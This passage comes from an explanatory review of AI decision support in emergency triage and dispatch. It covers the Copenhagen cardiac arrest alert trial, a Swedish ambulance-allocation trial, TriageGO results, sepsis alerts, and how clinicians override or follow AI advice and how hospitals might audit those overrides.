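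Participants in the workshop expected to need AI most for borderline patients, such as an older person who has fallen at home and might be seriously hurt. Wrong advice about such a patient would be harder to detect than an extreme drug dose. It would also be harder to include in a study, because researchers would first need experts to agree on how urgent the case was. Even with full medical records, Mastrianni and colleagues had to drop four possible cases because their two reviewing physicians disagreed about whether the child had needed blood.

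## A randomised trial on live emergency calls

The clinicians in the written cases and simulations knew that no patient would be harmed. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of AI advice for dispatchers triaging real emergency calls in Copenhagen. The researchers did not plant errors, because the model already made many.

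A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions at once. The dispatcher can talk a bystander through them, but first has to realise that the heart has stopped. Each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by about a tenth, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), in which Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues assessed the Copenhagen system with the team behind it.

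### How the trial worked

Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses (70%) and paramedics (30%). While they talk to the caller, software transcribes the conversation, and once a second a model estimates the probability of cardiac arrest from the words so far. The probability rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises further if the caller mentions blue lips. When it passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert doesn't show which words triggered it or how certain the model is. The model ignores background noise because an earlier version raised false alarms at the sound of passing buses or scraping chairs, which resembles the gasping that can accompany cardiac arrest.

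Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they acted on it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. According to Zicari and colleagues, they were also told to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them. For 5,242 of the flagged calls, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers checked the national cardiac arrest registry and excluded the 4,283 calls in which the alert had been false. They also excluded some true alerts, for example where someone had started resuscitation before calling, leaving 654 calls.

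| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). By a standard calculation from the counts, the true effect on recognition could be anywhere from nearly 2 percentage points worse to nearly 7 points better. The trial did not measure survival. The Copenhagen team told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several dispatch centres or about eight years.

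### Why four alerts in five were false

Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that had begun before the ambulance crew arrived. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. Applied to those calls, the two percentages give:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 944 | 166 | 1,110 |
| No cardiac arrest | 4,366 | 163,573 | 167,939 |
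| All calls | 5,310 | 163,739 | 169,049 |

The positive predictive value is 944 ÷ 5,310, or 17.8%, which matches the published figure. The total of 5,310 is lower than the 5,847 flagged calls, so the accuracy figures presumably leave some calls out. The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls that were not arrests, but there were 151 non-arrest calls for every arrest. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.4% for half of the alerts to be true.

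The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6% and the model's was 97.4%, so the model raised more than six times as many false alarms. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

Every alert was still worth a few seconds' thought, because it raised the probability of cardiac arrest from 1 in 152 to more than 1 in 6. The absence of an alert lowered the probability to about 1 in 1,000.

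Individual dispatchers had little chance to learn that the alerts were worth attention. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, and the software displayed 2,581 alerts during the 16-month randomised period, an average of about 40 per dispatcher. About 33 of those 40 would have been false. If false alerts arrived at random, the first ten alerts would all have been false for about one dispatcher in seven.

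Dispatchers would have recognised most of the correctly flagged arrests without an alert. When the alert was suppressed, they missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the analysis. If 17.8% of alerts are true and 9.5% of those concern an arrest the dispatcher would otherwise miss, only about one alert in 60 can help a dispatcher recognise an additional arrest. With 40 alerts each, many dispatchers would never have seen such an alert.

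Dispatchers' experience probably also made the alerts seem worse than they were. A dispatcher can recognise a false alert within seconds if the caller says the patient is talking, but if the dispatcher dismisses a true alert, the mistake becomes clear only when the ambulance arrives. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for crews to report back to dispatchers.

Some of the false alerts were understandable. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) had auditors examine the model's errors. In 28% of the false alerts, the caller had reported that the patient was unconscious, and in 13% the patient had irreversible signs of death. In the trial, dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the patients with false alerts. Many of those calls must have sounded serious to them too.

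### Did the dispatchers ignore good advice?

Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 296 of the 318 calls with a true alert on the screen. The other 22 are the clear candidates for under-reliance, and the group would have recognised those arrests too if it had heeded every alert. These counts support a narrower claim than that of Blomberg and colleagues, who concluded that the dispatchers appeared not to have complied with the alerts.

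Without alerts, this group would have missed about 30 arrests, based on the other group's miss rate of 9.5%. It missed 22, which suggests that the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about eight of those 30, or roughly a quarter. The true proportion could be anywhere from zero to more than half. The trial therefore gives no precise estimate of what matters most, which is how dispatchers responded when an alert contradicted them.

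The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The researchers chose its size to detect a 10-point difference in recognition, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without an alert, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had about a two-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant result.

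Across all 1,110 arrests, dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The trial's figure of 90.5% was higher because the analysis included only arrests that the model had also flagged, and these were evidently easier to recognise. Dispatchers recognised about 860 arrests in all. At the trial's rate, they would have recognised 854 of the 944 that the model flagged, and so only about six of the 166 that it missed. The two rates come from slightly different sets of calls, so six is not a reliable count, but Zicari and colleagues also report that the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, with the model missing fewer.

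Dispatchers and the model can miss the same cardiac arrests, because both have only the caller's words to go on. In their later analysis, Blomberg and colleagues found that callers had described a completely different condition in 31% of the arrests the model missed. In 28% the caller reported normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

The model's alerts also depended partly on the dispatcher's questions. A dispatcher who suspects cardiac arrest asks about consciousness and breathing, and the answers raise the model's estimate, so the alert may appear when the dispatcher is already close to recognising the arrest. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert when they saw it, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when they did not. Acting on every alert immediately could have saved those 20 seconds, but dispatchers seem mostly to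 have continued with the questions they were already asking.

Some of the 22 missed arrests may not have been recognisable during the call. Zicari and colleagues describe patients who collapsed while the caller was on the line, and others who had no symptoms when the alert appeared but were in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrived. A dispatcher who checked, heard that the patient was awake and breathing, and dismissed the alert would have followed the instructions, but the call would still have been counted as a missed arrest.

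The trial provides even less evidence about how dispatchers handled wrong alerts. The software also randomly showed or suppressed the 4,283 false alerts, so comparing the two groups could have directly measured errors of commission in live triage, by testing whether dispatchers sent more ambulances when they saw a false alert. But the main analysis excluded those calls, and the published figures on ambulance responses combine both groups.

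By those figures, dispatchers who always followed the model would have recognised 54 more arrests (the 22 missed with an alert and 32 missed without one), but would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 extra responses per additional arrest, and 2.7% more ambulances overall. A service with ambulances to spare might accept this more readily than one with patients already waiting.

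The trial also cannot measure errors of omission, such as dispatchers being reassured by a blank screen during the 166 or so arrests the model missed, because it randomised only calls with an alert. During the trial, a blank screen could also mean that the software had suppressed an alert or that the server was down, as it was for about a quarter of all calls. In daily use, the software displays every alert, so dispatchers have more reason to be reassured when none appears.

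### Obey, ignore or ask again

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) argue in *To explain or not to explain?* that unexplained alerts put dispatchers in an impossible position, because a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert must decide whether to follow it with no information for judging whether it is right. They call this an "epistemic gap" and doubt that such a tool supports a decision at all. Two of the trial's researchers co-authored the paper.

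As a remedy, they propose highlighting the words that contributed most to the alert. A dispatcher might then notice that a remark she had passed over early in the call had become important, or that the alert rested on a meaningless phrase. This could combine the model's higher sensitivity with the dispatcher's better specificity.

The main objection to explanations is the time they take, because the dispatcher would have to read them while listening to a frightened caller and deciding what to ask next. In the trial, dispatchers typically recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert anyway, so an explanation that took ten seconds to read would use up half the time it was meant to save. Amann and colleagues accept that explanations would have to be quick to grasp and that dispatchers would need training to use them. They also warn that the usual techniques only approximate how the model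 reached its output, so the highlighted words may not be the ones that influenced it. In the written-case experiments, explanations did not clearly help clinicians spot errors.

A dispatcher who doubts an alert can also ask again whether the patient is awake and breathing before deciding whether to follow it. This takes a few seconds and checks the patient's condition rather than the software's reasoning. The answer can still be wrong, since a bystander can mistake the gasping of cardiac arrest for normal breathing. But if dispatchers had to repeat those questions after every alert, a false alert would delay the call by a few seconds instead of tying up an ambulance.

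Zicari and colleagues raise the more drastic possibility of requiring dispatchers to obey the model. Since the model catches more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, letting them ignore it can be expected to lead to more deaths. That argument leaves out other patients who have to wait while responders deal with a false alarm.

We can only guess whether explanations would have changed the Copenhagen result. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers did not follow the alerts. She suggests lack of trust, poor training and the number of false alerts as plausible reasons. The training consisted of one-hour sessions at four staff meetings and a month in which the software displayed every alert. The base rates alone could account for much of the dispatchers' caution.

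### Later systems and a second trial

Copenhagen put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results appeared. Most research elsewhere has tested models on past calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, only two of which were randomised trials. One of the retrospective studies, by Byrsell and colleagues in Sweden, found that a model recognised 86% of cardiac arrests, at a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers.

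Results for broader triage are less impressive. In one of the reviewed studies, a model chose the right urgency level more often than call-centre specialists (60.8% compared with 47.6%) and over-triaged less, but it under-triaged slightly more (8.1% compared with 6.7%). In another, dispatchers were slightly more accurate than the model. None of the 11 studies that developed a new model tested it on independent data from elsewhere. None of the 18 reviewed studies was specifically about recognising stroke, although the review excluded conference papers and preprints. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another model, developed in Nanning, China, which uses dispatchers' written notes.

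The second randomised trial took place in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button, and the software randomly either marked the patient it rated most at risk or showed no advice. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient to send the ambulance to. The researchers counted the choice as correct if that patient turned out to have the highest National Early Warning Score, a measure of illness based on vital signs, or tied for it.

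Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The difference between having advice and not having it is barely significant (P = .047), and Spangler and colleagues found that rerunning the random procedure that filled in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. They also stopped the trial before the planned 1,500 situations so that one of them could include it in a doctoral thesis. A review by Lee and colleagues rated this trial as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

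The evidence that dispatchers used the advice is much stronger. They chose the patient the software recommended in 80.9% of situations when they could see the recommendation, and in 54.0% when they could not. The groups were unequal in size, possibly because dispatchers who received no advice repeated the comparison in the hope of getting some.

The dispatchers did worse on balance when they overrode the software. Following every recommendation would have produced the correct choice in 72.2% of situations, 3.9 percentage points more than the dispatchers achieved. They overrode about 126 of the 660 recommendations, and by this measure roughly 26 more overrides changed a right choice to a wrong one than a wrong choice to a right one. A dispatcher might have had good reasons that vital signs do not capture, such as severe pain, but the dispatchers' accuracy was similarly modest on the trial's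 other outcome, which combined treatment, hospital admission and death.

The software also marked each recommendation as high confidence (red) or low confidence (orange). High-confidence recommendations were more accurate, identifying the sickest patient in 78.5% of situations, compared with 67.4% for low-confidence ones. Yet dispatchers followed both kinds almost equally often, at 81.7% and 80.3% respectively.

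Swedish dispatchers had requested the advice and had to send the ambulance to someone, so following the advice did not tie up an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, dispatchers had not requested the alerts, most of which were false, and following one could mean sending vehicles that would otherwise have stayed free. The Swedish patients were also less urgent, but the trials differed in too many other ways to attribute the Swedish dispatchers' readiness to follow advice to the lower stakes.

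Spangler and colleagues found no clear sign that dispatchers followed the tool less as they got used to it. They estimated that the odds of following a recommendation fell by 2% each month, but this could be due to chance (P = .07). If the decline was real and continued, the odds would halve in just under three years.

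## Triage AI in daily hospital use

In daily use, every nurse sees the triage tool's advice, so hospitals lack the comparison groups that the Copenhagen and Swedish trials created by hiding some of the advice. But hospitals have records of hundreds of thousands of visits. Researchers have used such records to compare triage before and after a hospital adopted a tool, and to compare nurses' forecasts with a model's. It is much harder to tell from these records whether a nurse was right to override the tool.

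### The recommendation at the desk

The risk model that three American departments introduced between 2021 and 2023 is sold as TriageGO. It runs inside the electronic health record, and nurses enter only what they would have entered anyway. The vendor, Beckman Coulter, promises "no change in workflow at intake" on its product page, *TriageGO*.

For the 68-year-old woman who felt sick and exhausted, the nurse records that she walked in, has a heart rate of 104 and currently has diabetes. The software uses entries like these to estimate her chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. Levin and colleagues define emergency surgery as surgery within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next. The woman's estimates might be 2% for critical care, 0.3% for emergency surgery and 40% for admission (invented figures). If the first two are too low to trigger level 1 or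 2, the 40% might put her at level 3.

The software's listed inputs don't include her colour or how she looks when she stands up. Heart attack is also not one of the three outcomes it predicts. If she has a small heart attack and recovers on an ordinary ward, the software counts her only as an admission. It could therefore estimate all three probabilities well and still recommend a level an experienced nurse would consider too low.

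Other hospitals use similar tools. The 2025 survey *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* covers nine emergency departments in Shanghai that were piloting the same system. The system takes vital signs directly from the hospital's records, which should prevent some typing errors, and analyses the wording of the patient's complaint.

### Before and after at three emergency departments

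The main study of TriageGO in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. They compared the 180 days before the tool arrived at each of the three departments with 180 days afterwards, a total of 174,648 visits. Levin and colleagues give the levels that nurses assigned, from which the top row of percentages follows by subtraction:

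| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Level 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The nurses evidently used the tool, because triage changed substantially. If the patients were similar in both periods, nurses assigned at least 11.5% of visits a different triage level than they would have before. The net shift was towards less urgent levels.

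More low-acuity patients could mean more under-triage, but the nurses also identified more of the patients who went on to die in hospital or enter intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. They gave level 1 or 2 to almost exactly as many patients as before, although total visits had risen by 9%, so the improvement did not come from labelling more people as urgent.

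Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute drop to the tool. The wait for a first treatment area fell too. Jikguard reports that critically ill patients gained the most, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner.

Chest pain became more common among the patients whom nurses placed at levels 4 and 5. Many of those with chest pain probably had a strained muscle or indigestion and had been waiting too long under the old rules. But the study did not cover longer-term outcomes, so its results would not include a heart attack diagnosed a week later at another hospital.

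A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the tool's effects from those of other changes at the same time. The 180 days before and after the tool's introduction fall in different halves of the year, so a department that introduced it in spring compared a winter with a summer. The first department introduced it in May 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospital. Staff may also have triaged more carefully because a new system was monitoring their choices. The three departments started at different times, which makes a single outside event less likely to explain the results at all of them, but Levin and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences may remain.

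The way the study measured success also favoured the tool, because one of the outcomes it used to judge triage was critical care, which TriageGO predicts. A nurse who assigned level 2 to a patient in severe pain from a kidney stone would have followed the Emergency Severity Index correctly, but the decision would not have improved the nurse's result on that measure.

Several of the researchers have a stake in the product. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and is entitled to royalties from it, as are Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson. Hinson co-authored the 2025 study. By 2026, both men worked for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the corporation that owns the vendor, and Taylor reported research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties do not make the figures wrong, but no independent team has a comparable result from another hospital system.

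### How often nurses override, and in which direction

The nurses in Taylor's study saw the AI's recommended triage level, recorded whether they agreed, and then assigned their own. The researchers grouped the nurses by how often they agreed. According to the results quoted by Jikguard, nurses with high agreement rates generally outperformed the AI alone, while those with low agreement rates always did worse.

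A nurse who always agreed with the AI would score the same as it did, so the high-agreement nurses can only have beaten it through the cases in which they disagreed. Their result therefore doesn't show that nurses should agree more. Suppose that, of 100 critically ill patients, the tool gives 80 a high level. A nurse who raises 8 of the 20 it missed and lowers 3 of the 80 it caught identifies 85. A colleague who raises 8 and lowers 15 identifies only 73, because she is worse at choosing when to override. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement, with or without the tool.

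The direction of nurses' overrides matters as much as their frequency. A nurse who only raises the recommended level keeps every patient the tool has caught, so her sensitivity will equal or exceed the tool's even if she chooses which patients to raise at random. The downside is over-triage. A nurse who only lowers levels can never exceed the tool's sensitivity. An overall override rate of 20% could describe either nurse. Levin and colleagues, who had the same hospitals' data, report neither how often the nurses overrode the tool nor whether they mostly moved patients up or down. The downward shift in the table doesn't show which direction was more common, because nurses could have accepted many recommendations of level 4 and still raised others.

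*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* gives a range of 76% to 92% from Canadian and Australian studies for agreement between AI recommendations and the assessments of expert nurses. Like many published agreement rates, these figures don't show how often working nurses change their minds, or decline to, after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Some of that agreement would also occur by chance. If two people assigned patients to the three bands in the table at random, in the proportions that the nurses used before TriageGO, they would agree on 37% of patients. Agreement of 76% is well above that, but it still means disagreement on about one patient in four, and the figure alone doesn't show whether those patients had minor complaints, such as sore throats, or potentially serious ones, such as chest pain.

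The conditions under which nurses record an override can change the rate too. A TechTarget report describes the introduction of another triage tool, KATE AI, at an American health system where experienced nurses worried about inaccurate advice and their own liability. Managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association to assure them that they had the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. Without such a promise, a nurse may choose the recommended level because she doesn't want to explain a disagreement later. Her hospital would record high agreement and could easily mistake it for trust. (Nurses' own reasons for overriding come up in the next section.)

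A better record would include the triage level the nurse had in mind before seeing the AI's advice. Nurses may not have time to record this for every patient, but a department could do it for a few hundred a month.

### Nurses' forecasts and a model's

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York whether they expected patients to be admitted. The nurses answered yes or no at the end of triage. The study covered 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, and a model trained on earlier visits predicted admission for the same patients.

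The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases and identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted. When the model predicted admission at an estimated probability of 30% or more, it was right in 85.4% of cases and identified 70.8% of admitted patients. Raising the cut-off to 50% increased the model's accuracy to 86.7%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's at that cut-off did not improve accuracy, which was 86.2%.

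The nurses' figures imply that about 20% of these patients were admitted, so always predicting no admission would also have been about 80% accurate. The model's advantage is easier to see in the predictions of admission, of which 60.6% were correct for the model at the 30% cut-off and 52.2% for the nurses.

The result may understate what nurses can add to a good model, because the model already used much of what they knew. Its inputs included the triage note and the acuity level the nurse had just assigned, and that level was one of its strongest predictors, along with age and medical history. The nurse's yes-or-no answer therefore partly repeated information she had already given. A fairer test of her contribution would remove the note and acuity level from the model and measure how much worse it performed.

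The method of combining the nurse's and the model's predictions was also crude. The nurse's answer counted as a vote, and the system forecast admission if more than half of the votes favoured it. If the model and the nurse each had one vote, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could cancel a forecast admission but never add one that the model had missed. The nurse's vote also carried the same weight however sure she was, and the Mount Sinai nurses had no way to record their confidence. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident, and its authors suggested letting nurses overrule the tool in those cases.

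Admission also differs from acuity, because many patients who needed prompt attention did not then need a hospital bed. Only 38.6% of the patients at level 2 were admitted, and even at level 1 more than a third were not.

The nurses did not see the model's forecasts, so the study contains no overrides or errors of commission. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system planned to test the model in live use, where its effect on staff could be measured.

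### An implausible mortality difference

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study from Istanbul, reports much larger benefits than either of these. It compared Infermedica, a commercial system that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category, with the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System, using 6,000 patients for each method. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47), and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

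The paper describes the allocation of patients as randomised but the study as observational. Random allocation should have given each group about the same share of very ill patients. But a classification based on vital signs and symptoms on arrival put 9.9% of the Infermedica patients at "poor" risk, compared with 20.0% of the Manchester patients. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large in groups of 6,000. Either sicker patients went to the Manchester group, or the classification depended on the triage method it was used to evaluate.

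Sicker patients could explain much of the result. Suppose only poor-risk patients had complications, and at the same rate whichever method the nurse used. Having twice as many of them would raise the complication rate from 4.42% to about 8.9%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference. The statistical model adjusted for vital signs and other illnesses, but adjustment is unreliable when the groups differ this much for unexplained reasons.

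The implied number of deaths is also hard to believe. By a standard calculation, a confidence interval as narrow as 0.32 to 0.47 implies roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups. About 4% of them would have died during the emergency visit, even though the study excluded patients who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

Other details are inconsistent. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the error table counts them out of 6,000. In 300 charts, the reported rates of 0.93% and 2.70% would be about three and eight errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every patient's satisfaction score fell between 8 and 10 for Infermedica, 7 and 9 for the Emergency Severity Index, and 6 and 8 for the Manchester system. The ethics committee approved the study as an analysis of routine care seven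 months after data collection had ended, but the hospital routinely used a different, three-colour system.

Boğa warns that the study can't establish cause and effect. Given these problems, the study provides no usable estimate of how many lives the software might save. It also has no data on how often nurses accepted Infermedica's recommendation, so even sound mortality figures would not have shown whether nurses caught the software's mistakes or the software caught theirs.

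### Why the record rarely shows who was right

Hospitals can't easily judge from patient outcomes whether an override was correct, because the triage level itself affects those outcomes. This problem remains even if a hospital has good records, honest nurses and a count of every override.

Return to the woman with nausea. Suppose she is having a heart attack, and TriageGO recommends level 3. She has no chest pain, so she doesn't trigger the hospital's rule for an immediate ECG. Her story could go like this:

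| | Nurse overrides and assigns level 2 | Nurse accepts level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First ECG | After 10 minutes | After 2 hours |
| What follows | Early treatment, then two days on an ordinary ward | Her heart rhythm fails in the waiting room |
| Critical care | No | Yes |
| Verdict from the outcome | Level 3 was enough, so the override was unnecessary | Level 3 was too low, so the nurse followed bad advice |

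The patient has the same illness in both columns, and the AI's recommendation of level 3 was dangerous in both. In the first column, the override looks like a mistake because it prevented the harm that would have shown it was needed. To judge the override, the hospital would need to know what would have happened to her at level 3, which it never observes.

An audit that judges overrides by patient outcomes can miss many that were needed, because prompt treatment can prevent the outcome being counted. Suppose clinicians override the AI 1,000 times to raise a patient to level 2, and 50 of those patients would have needed intensive care if they had waited. Prompt treatment keeps 30 of the 50 out of intensive care, so the record shows only 20 admissions. An auditor who counts only those admissions will miss 30 of the 50 overrides that were needed. The auditor will conclude that 98% of the overrides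 were unnecessary, when the true figure is 95%.

Overrides that lower the level raise the opposite problem. Suppose the tool recommends level 2 for the woman, but the nurse suspects a stomach bug and assigns level 4. She goes to the quick route for minor complaints, where a clinician gives her anti-sickness tablets and sends her home without an ECG. The record contains no heart attack because nobody looked for one, so the lower level looks right. Patients with a high level get more tests and closer watching, so staff find more of their illnesses, which biases the comparison between levels.

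Patients who give up waiting can drop out of the data. Levin and colleagues excluded 3,925 visits, 2.2% of the total, because the patient left before staff decided where to send them. This is reasonable in a study of costs, but in a study of triage errors it could hide the very patients whose urgency was underrated, since patients assigned a more urgent level, such as level 2, have less time to leave.

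Hospitals can reduce these problems, though not cheaply. Experts can review a random sample of visits using only what the nurse could have known, without seeing the level that the nurse or the tool chose. The sample has to include agreements as well as overrides, or the review will miss errors that the nurse and the tool share. Following patients for 30 days, including at other hospitals, would find some of the missed heart attacks. Some protocols give every patient with certain symptoms the same early test whatever their level, as the Californian hospitals did with rapid ECGs. Hospitals can use the results of such tests to check both high and low levels. A hospital could also withhold the tool's recommendation for a random share of visits, as Copenhagen did with its alerts. This would directly measure the tool's effect on nurses, but might deprive them of good advice.

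### Sepsis alerts and the habit of dismissing them

Hospitals have more experience with sepsis alerts than with triage tools. These alerts warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, mostly after triage, on wards and in treatment areas. They are the best-known example of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them, especially false ones.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software. The model flagged 6,971 (18%) of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and caught the other 843, so about 12% of flagged stays were true alerts. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of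 those 843 stays, which means roughly one flagged stay in 38 offered a chance to improve on the care they were already giving. The study did not measure how staff responded to the alerts, but a doctor who saw this rate every day would have good reason to start ignoring them.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, a report that year by the health news outlet STAT, the new version relied less on clinicians' orders for antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The change in inputs matters because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, and an alert based on her order repeats that suspicion. A triage tool that reads a nurse's note can likewise repeat the nurse's own theory.

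Clinicians responded better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed and studied at five hospitals. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians rejected most of the alerts but usually evaluated them first, which is a better sign than a high acceptance rate alone. It suggests that clinicians can often disagree with a system's alerts without starting to ignore them.

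Whether clinicians saved lives by reviewing the alerts is harder to determine. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly. An alert is easier to confirm for a patient with a fever and an obvious infection than for one whose only symptom is confusion, and the first patient may also be easier to treat. A crowded night could also delay both the confirmation and the rest of the patient's care. Adjusting for severity removes part of the resulting bias, but the same kind of bias remains and also makes triage overrides hard to judge.

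Developers have also tried to predict sepsis when patients arrive at the emergency department. In *Lack of Data Is a Challenge for ED Sepsis AI Tools*, a researcher named Schrager describes a model meant to identify patients who might deteriorate, before they are left too long in the waiting room. In testing, it found patients with sepsis who would otherwise have been missed. It had not reached daily use, partly because of regulatory changes, so nobody yet knew how often a charge nurse with a full waiting room would act on its warnings.

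## What happens after an error is noticed

Noticing a wrong AI recommendation protects the patient only if someone then acts. The clinician can assign a different triage level, ask a colleague or reassess the patient. She can later report the error, and the hospital or developer can change or withdraw the tool. Some of these steps are well documented, but others have mainly just been recommended.

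### A refused order in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused to act on an AI alert. He was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

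Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert may have been right, since the woman could well have had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that called for the same treatment after every alert, so a study of the alert's accuracy might have counted this case as a success. Hart also had to disagree with a senior colleague who was relaying the advice, which is harder than rejecting a number on a screen.

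The account comes mainly from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. The account also can't show how often nurses refuse, because a nurse who gave in and started the fluids would be much less likely to tell a reporter.

### From an override to a withdrawn tool

Overrides are the best-documented response to a recommendation that a clinician thinks is wrong. For example, nurses who used TriageGO recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. But an override corrects only one patient's triage level. Unless someone at the hospital or the vendor studies the overrides, the software will probably make the same mistake with the next similar patient.

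Second opinions are harder to trace. Hart got one because a physician happened to be within earshot. The doctors in the London sepsis simulation often wanted senior help, but their requests were hypothetical. It is not known how often triage nurses consult a colleague about an AI recommendation.

Repeat triage is mostly a recommendation. A nurse who reassesses waiting patients at set intervals can correct a wrong triage level even if nobody had noticed the mistake, regardless of who or what assigned the level. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers were similarly instructed to repeat their key questions after an alert, but the main results do not include how often they did.

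Developers have changed tools after errors were found. The Copenhagen team stopped its model from reacting to background noise, and Epic revised its sepsis model after criticism of its accuracy.

Outside triage, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and later withdrew it. The device is a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts reported changes in vital signs but did not show what had changed. Nurses had heard that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that vital signs change late in such a stroke, and that the sensor did not measure earlier signs such as slurred speech.

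The hospital stopped using the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors. It could compare the two because it had kept the existing monitors running alongside the device.

### Why incident reports rarely mention the AI

There are no widely known regulator's notices or public investigations about a patient mis-triaged on AI advice. This is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because an AI error that a nurse accepts looks like an ordinary triage error.

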